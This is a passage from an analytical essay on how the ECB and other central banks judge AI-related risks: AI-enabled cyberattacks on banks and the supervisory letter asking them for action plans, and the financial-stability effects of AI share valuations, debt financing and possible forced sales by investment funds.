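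The comparison with nuclear treaties best supports the claim that rivals can agree on limits when both have something to lose. It is a weaker guide to what those limits should be, because the treaties rely on controlling materials that are hard to produce and that inspectors can count, whereas anyone who obtains an AI model's files can copy them. Banks also need the models they fear, because a tool that finds weaknesses for an attacker can find them for the system's owner. So although a non-nuclear state is safer if its neighbours have no bomb, a bank without access to the best models may be at a disadvantage against attackers.

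*A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, similarly argues that the medium-term effect on systemic cyber risk depends on who can use the most advanced tools, who has the computing power to run them, and what incentives attackers and defenders have. An agreement to restrict the strongest models would therefore need an exception for defenders, and someone would have to decide which banks qualify.

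### The letter to chief executives

Claudia Buch signed the letter, which went out on 7 July, the day the ESRB published its warning. Euronews reports that it went to the 110 banks that the ECB directly supervised. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) describes the shift as long-term and not tied to any single tool. Buch gave the banks until 31 October to submit an action plan with concrete measures, resources, named responsibilities and a timetable.

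Buch's most urgent requests concern basic maintenance. Banks should know what software they run, including components from outside companies and open-source projects, and protect any systems that can be reached from the internet. They should prepare to install more patches more often, with enough staff, and check that their technology suppliers can keep pace. Over the longer term, they should replace old systems that no longer receive patches and divide their networks so that an intruder who gets into one part cannot easily reach the rest. Buch also tells them to assume that attackers will get through the outer defences.

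Faster patching is also risky, because a faulty patch can stop a system as effectively as an attack can. If many banks install the same faulty patch on the same night, their systems could fail at the same time. Buch acknowledges the conflict between speed and stability in general terms when she asks for rapid corrections that still keep operations stable. Banks can patch quickly with less risk if they have a good test environment and a quick way to reverse changes, both of which depend partly on money and staff.

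Buch's letter is based on DORA, which already requires banks to manage technology risk. It creates no new rule and mentions no penalty. Buch asks banks to apply their existing obligations to a threat that has become faster and larger, and she places responsibility on their boards, including for outsourced services. A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) nevertheless calls the letter a material escalation of what supervisors expect. Each bank's supervisory team discusses the plan with the bank and monitors its progress, so a bank that submits a weak plan can expect further questions.

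To give banks time for the extra work, Buch also postponed the ECB's annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider changes to inspections case by case. This was sensible, since the specialists who answer supervisors' questions are often the same people who fix the systems. But the ECB will receive the questionnaire's information five months late, while the threat is changing quickly.

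No results from the 110 plans seem to have been published. Buch promised to compare the plans across banks and share the conclusions with the banks, but did not mention publishing them. Keeping the details confidential makes sense, because a list of common weaknesses would also help attackers. But without at least some aggregate figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the letter has made banks safer.

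### Why attackers may have the advantage

Gardó, Klaus and Wendelborn, three of the four economists who wrote the 2024 box, returned to the subject in November with Guido Pistorius in *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), a special feature in the *Financial Stability Review*. The 2024 box had left open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. The special feature says AI could put defenders at a disadvantage, at least in the near term, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026).

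Much of the ECB's argument is about cost. Cheap AI agents make attacks easier to launch, while defenders pay for the most advanced models, follow rules on using them, and decide more slowly because they are regulated. A criminal can try a new tool the day it appears and lose little if it fails, but a bank must first check that connecting the tool to its payment system won't leak data or interrupt payments.

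Chinese models matched Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests four months after its April release. These models generally cost much less than American ones, and users can often download and modify them. Restricting access to an American model therefore delays the spread of its simpler abilities by only months. However, only the most advanced models could complete the harder tests, so criminals using cheap models did not have the full abilities of Mythos.

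Downloadable models can also help defenders. A bank can run one on its own computers, so a US export ban cannot cut off access and confidential code need not leave the bank. This gives European banks an alternative to the American models, though a less capable one for the hardest work. Slow decisions and regulatory checks remain whichever model they choose, so these may be a more lasting disadvantage than the price.

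The feature's data on actual attacks are weaker evidence. They come from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, a database of publicly reported attacks that have a political dimension or involve critical infrastructure. The database broadened its criteria in February 2023, which may explain part of the later rise, and its most recent figures are incomplete because some attacks are reported late. It also leaves out many ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, even though profit-seeking criminals are a major threat to banks. The economists' case therefore depends more on test results and relative costs than on a measured increase in attacks on finance.

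Central bankers elsewhere reached a similar view. In August Andrew Bailey told G20 finance ministers that AI changes the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, ranked such attacks above every other threat to financial stability, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*.

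### Can ordinary security keep up?

There is a good case that AI will eventually favour defenders. A bank can search its own code before attackers see it, and a software company that fixes a flaw can protect all its customers. If AI finds old flaws faster than programmers create new ones, attackers will have fewer to exploit. *A Mythos moment?* therefore calls it essential to use advanced models quickly to review and repair software. Buch's letter refers banks to the British government guidance *Retaining defensive advantage in the age of frontier AI cyber capabilities*, which assumes that defenders already have an advantage.

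Buch also writes that AI does not introduce entirely new risks, and many of her recommendations are standard good practice, such as accurate inventories, strong login checks and tested backups. If most AI-assisted attacks use familiar methods, these measures should stop most of them. The difficulty is that stopping most attacks may not be enough when their number rises. Suppose a bank blocks 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

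1 − 0.999^n

With 100 attempts a year, this is about 10%. With 10,000, a breach is almost certain, and the bank should expect about ten.

Real attempts are not independent, which helps the defender. If 10,000 attackers try a flaw that the bank has already patched, all of them fail. The calculation is more accurate when AI produces many different attempts, or when a bank has thousands of systems and overlooks a few. A single breach also need not become a crisis, because divided networks can contain it and a bank that can restore its data quickly may reopen before other banks run short of cash. The recovery exercises of 2024 therefore remain relevant, even though they predate models like Mythos.

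The argument for ordinary security also depends on banks having it. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review of banks found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of them, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. A deficiency may be minor, and the figure does not measure how many attacks would succeed. Still, it suggests that many banks are some way from benefiting from AI for defence, because they first have to finish work that was due before these models appeared.

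A bank cannot install a patch that its supplier has not written, and if the supplier serves the whole industry, all its customers have to wait. Clancy (2026) reported in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* that European authorities faced calls in early December to find "quick and dirty" answers to a possible AI cyber crisis and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. The July letter could reach those companies only through their customers, and DORA's overseers can only recommend that critical providers patch faster.

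## AI share prices and the debt behind them

A pension fund that owns shares or bonds of AI companies can lose money on AI even if it doesn't use AI and has never been hacked. The ECB has warned since November 2024 that a fall in the value of these companies could spread through investment funds to the rest of the financial system. Its first warnings were mostly about expensive shares, but the latest are just as much about debt, because AI companies now borrow heavily to build data centres.

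Many investors have this exposure without choosing it. Seven American technology companies, the "Magnificent 7", make up roughly 40% of the S&P 500, the main US share index, according to *AI and the euro area economy*, a speech by ECB Executive Board member Lane (2026). A saver who buys a fund that tracks the index puts about 40 cents of every euro into them. If those seven lost half their value and all other shares stayed the same, the index would fall by about 20%. European shares carry much less of this risk. ASML and SAP, two large European firms with high AI exposure, account for about 4% of the comparable European index.

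The euro area's exposure comes largely from its investors' US assets. Euro area households have about €440 billion exposed to US technology shares, according to an ECB estimate cited in *ECB varnar* (Colliander, 2026).

### From expensive shares to record borrowing

In November 2024 the ECB's Financial Stability Review raised the possibility of an AI-related bubble, because a few large companies accounted for so much of the stock market's value and profits. It also warned that some investment funds held little cash compared with what their investors could withdraw at short notice. A sharp fall in prices could force these funds to sell, which would push prices down further.

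A year later, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2025* said that share prices had repeatedly reached record highs and that the market had become even more concentrated. Euro area non-banks had concentrated their holdings heavily in dollar assets, so they would probably lose money if technology companies' earnings disappointed. But the ECB also gave reasons why the high prices might be justified. The "hyperscalers", which run the largest data centres, had high profit margins, fast-growing earnings, little debt and businesses besides AI. In the dotcom bubble of 2000, by contrast, investors paid hard-to-explain prices for internet companies that made no profit.

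The point about debt weakened in March 2026, when Lane said that AI investment had become too large for even these very profitable companies to fund from their own cash. He said they had begun to issue more debt and increasingly to use private credit, meaning loans from investors outside banks and public markets. The May 2026 Review discussed private credit for AI firms and data centres. EconoTimes' *ECB Vice-President Vujčić Ties Market Finance Push to Stronger Safeguards* (2026) noted that the Review also warned that non-banks' borrowing and shortages of cash could add to market stress.

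Private credit is hard to monitor because the loans rarely trade, so a loss may not show up in any price for months. But Lane pointed out that private credit funds can by design hold hard-to-sell assets for longer, which makes a rush of forced sales less likely. Private credit in the euro area is also still very small compared with the United States.

By November 2026 borrowing had become central to the warnings. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, discussed it on 16 November in his speech *Risks and resilience in the euro area financial system* (2026). According to Colliander's report, the large cloud and AI infrastructure companies had issued record amounts of debt that year and increasingly raised money off their balance sheets. The ECB expects the big American technology companies to invest $5.5 trillion in total by 2030. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) said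 in June that these companies finance about half of their AI investment in credit markets. If that share applied to the whole sum, they would borrow about $2.75 trillion.

Adrian was also concerned that the chips bought with this money may wear out or become obsolete quickly, while the debt that paid for them can run for many years. If a company pays for chips with a ten-year bond and has to replace them after five years, it has to buy new chips while it still owes money for the old ones. A company with strong profits can manage this, but one whose profits disappoint may have to borrow more just as lenders become cautious.

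### Suppliers who fund their customers

Some demand for chips and computing power comes from companies that the sellers have funded. In this arrangement, called circular financing, a chipmaker or cloud company invests in an AI laboratory, which then commits to buying the investor's hardware or services.

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and owns a stake in a fast-growing customer, but no household or other business has yet paid anything for AI. An investor who looks only at the chipmaker's sales cannot tell whether the money came from AI customers or from the chipmaker itself. In the foreword to the November 2026 Review, Vujčić writes that circular financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

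Such deals can be sound. Manufacturers in many industries help customers pay for their products, and if the laboratory earns $15 billion from its users, the chipmaker's investment will have been a good one. The risk is that both companies depend on the same forecast. If users pay less than expected, the chipmaker loses a customer and also has to write down its stake in that customer. A lender that had lent to both companies to spread its risk would find both in trouble at once.

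### American debt in European portfolios

Drawing on an ECB blog post, the journalist Federica Meta (2026) reported in *AI, le Big Tech Usa aumentano le emissioni di bond in euro* that Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have turned to borrowing in euros. A European insurer that buys only euro bonds, to avoid currency risk, can now lend directly to the companies behind the AI boom. In the November 2026 Review, the box *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026) covers AI debt in general, and the box *Big tech’s growing presence in the euro-denominated bond market* (Vaz Cruz, 2026) covers the euro bonds and their buyers.

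So far, the euro bonds seem to have caused little trouble. In a letter to two members of the European Parliament on 6 November, Lagarde (2026) wrote that euro area investors had absorbed them smoothly. The large bond sales had raised the technology companies' own borrowing costs, but ECB analysts found only small, temporary effects on similar companies' bonds and no significant effect on government bond yields. The bonds may help other borrowers by attracting more investors to the euro market. Lagarde added that AI-related borrowing was still at an early stage and that she expected it to grow substantially and involve many more companies.

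In his speech ten days later, Vujčić put more emphasis on the risks, saying that AI companies' borrowing could compete with governments' and raise financing costs or crowd out other investment. He was describing a future risk, which is compatible with Lagarde's description of the evidence to date. The ECB has found no significant sign that AI companies are already making it more expensive for European governments to borrow, although the speech read alone could give that impression.

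### From bad news to forced sales

The ECB's scenario begins with disappointing news about earnings, financing or how quickly businesses adopt AI. According to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026), the ECB said that competition from cheaper models could threaten the earnings that support share prices. If a cheap model does the same work as an expensive one, customers save money, but the company that borrowed to build the expensive model earns less. Many investors could therefore lose money even if AI succeeds as a technology.

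Current prices reflect expectations of very large future profits, so a modest disappointment could cause a steep fall. Some fund investors would then want their money back. Many funds let investors withdraw at short notice, even though they may need weeks to sell their assets at a fair price.

In an example with invented numbers, a fund is worth €1,000 million after the first fall in prices, with 3% in cash and the rest in corporate bonds. Its investors withdraw 8%, or €80 million. The cash covers €30 million, so the manager has to sell bonds to raise the other €50 million. Many similar funds are selling at the same time, and buyers pay only 95% of the previous price. The fund must therefore sell bonds that were worth €52.6 million.

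The fund keeps bonds that were worth €917.4 million before the sales and are now worth €871.5 million. Without the price drop, the remaining investors would have had €920 million, so they have lost about 5%. Almost all of this loss comes from the lower price of the bonds the fund kept, and the rest comes from the bonds it sold. Everyone else who owns those bonds, including insurers that faced no withdrawals, has the same 5% loss. The fund has no cash left, so it must sell more bonds to meet any further withdrawals.

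With 8% in cash, the fund would not have had to sell anything that day. It held less, so its investors have a reason to leave early, as in Anand and colleagues' simulated fund. Hedge funds that invest borrowed money may have to sell even if none of their investors withdraw, because falling prices reduce the value of the assets they have pledged to their lenders.

Finally, stress could spread from funds to banks. Funds keep deposits at banks and buy banks' bonds, so funds that need cash may withdraw deposits or stop lending to banks at the same time. Banks also lend to some funds and may not get all their money back. In November 2025 the ECB warned that these growing links could expose weaknesses in how banks fund themselves.

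### Why banks look safer than funds

The ECB judges that a fall in AI-related assets would have no material direct effect on banks. Lane's speech helps explain why. Young AI companies have few physical assets to offer as security and may not make a profit for years, so they rely on venture capital rather than bank loans. The large technology companies turned to bonds and private credit when their own cash ran short. In the euro area, more than half of private credit over the past three years went to healthcare and to information technology and other media, compared with only about 5% of bank lending.

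Banks also have plenty of capital and cash and make good profits, so they could absorb some losses. But figures for lending by sector don't capture all of their exposure. If a bank lends to a private credit fund, which then lends to a data centre, the bank's records show a loan to a financial firm, even though the bank may still lose money on AI. Vujčić mentioned private credit's links to banks and insurers as a concern, along with high borrowing and a lack of transparency.

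Among non-banks, the November 2026 Review describes insurers and pension funds as coping with rising yields and volatile markets, but warns of rising leverage and withdrawals at investment funds. According to Colliander, funds have increased their AI exposure through both shares and bonds, so a single piece of bad news could reduce the value of both. Bonds usually give a fund some protection when shares fall, but less if the same companies issued both.

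### What the ECB wants for funds

Vujčić's proposals for non-banks mostly address the step in this chain where withdrawals lead to forced sales. He wants withdrawal terms to match how quickly a fund can sell its assets. If investors in the hypothetical fund had to give 90 days' notice, the manager could sell the bonds gradually and might get close to the full price. But investors could no longer get their money at once, and some would probably choose another product.

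He also wants stronger cash buffers for money market funds, which companies use almost like bank accounts. The ECB is considering limits on hedge funds' borrowing, and in 2025 it called for better data on private markets and for stress tests of the whole financial system. Such tests would help because no single fund can tell how many others will be selling the same bonds. Vujčić supports keeping banks' existing capital buffers, according to EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026).

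These measures matter more because European policymakers also want investors to provide more of the money for risky new companies, so that Europe can keep up with the United States and China. Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026) reported that Vujčić agrees Europe needs more market-based finance but says it will require new rules. Europe's small private credit market puts its AI start-ups at a disadvantage, but it also limits losses if the boom ends badly. If the market grows before the rules are ready, more of the financial system will depend on firms over which the ECB has no macroprudential powers.

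### Two years without a crash

Share prices rose substantially after the first warning. They fell sharply worldwide in April 2025 because of US tariffs, but soon recovered and reached new records by November 2025. In November 2026 the ECB again described strong gains driven by enthusiasm for AI, despite some recent volatility. By June 2026 some chipmakers were still very highly valued, but share prices in parts of the software industry had fallen steeply, partly because investors feared that AI would replace software companies' products.

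Two years without a crash are weak evidence about whether the ECB was right. Suppose one economist puts the annual chance of a crash at 15% and another puts it at 5%. The first would expect a 72% chance of two years without a crash and the second a 90% chance, so neither would be surprised if none happened. Waiting also can't disprove a warning that something "could" happen if the warning gives no date.

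The ECB's account of how a crash would spread is easier to check. The fall in share prices in April 2025 was a small test, and the ECB says that non-banks came through it relatively well, so a sharp drop in prices does not always lead to forced sales. But prices recovered quickly then, and a long decline caused by poor AI earnings would give investors more time to withdraw their money. The ECB could make its warnings easier to test by publishing how much it expects funds to lose and sell if US technology shares fall by, say, 30%. Economists could then compare that estimate with what happens in the next large fall.

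In 2025 the ECB stressed the differences between the AI boom and the dotcom bubble, including the AI companies' low debt. In 2026 it drew parallels and warned that a wave of large share listings could be a sign of exuberance late in a boom, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). New listings were on course to exceed their dotcom peak relative to the size of the US economy, and Vujčić said that such peaks have often coincided with peaks in share prices. The ECB changed its tone after the companies changed how they finance themselves, which makes the 2026 warning more credible than a repeat of an earlier one would be.

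Adrian was calmer at the ECB's Sintra forum on 30 June, where he said in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026) that the boom did not look like a classic bubble so far. Earlier in the year, valuation pressures in the S&P 500 had been around the 95th percentile, meaning higher than at about 95% of times in the past. By June they were closer to the 80th, because prices had adjusted somewhat and earnings had kept exceeding expectations. If a company's share price rises by 15% while its earnings rise by 25%, the share becomes cheaper relative to earnings.

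He also argued that in a bubble, prices would rise indiscriminately, whereas investors were still telling strong companies from weak ones. But investors who are far too optimistic about AI would also buy chipmakers and sell the software companies they expect AI to replace, so this is weaker evidence against a bubble than it seems. The earnings are better evidence, but some of them come from customers who pay with borrowed money or with money from their own suppliers. Adrian himself said the key issue was whether the profits would last. He doubted that AI companies could keep charging as much for their models, because they compete with one another and with open-source models.
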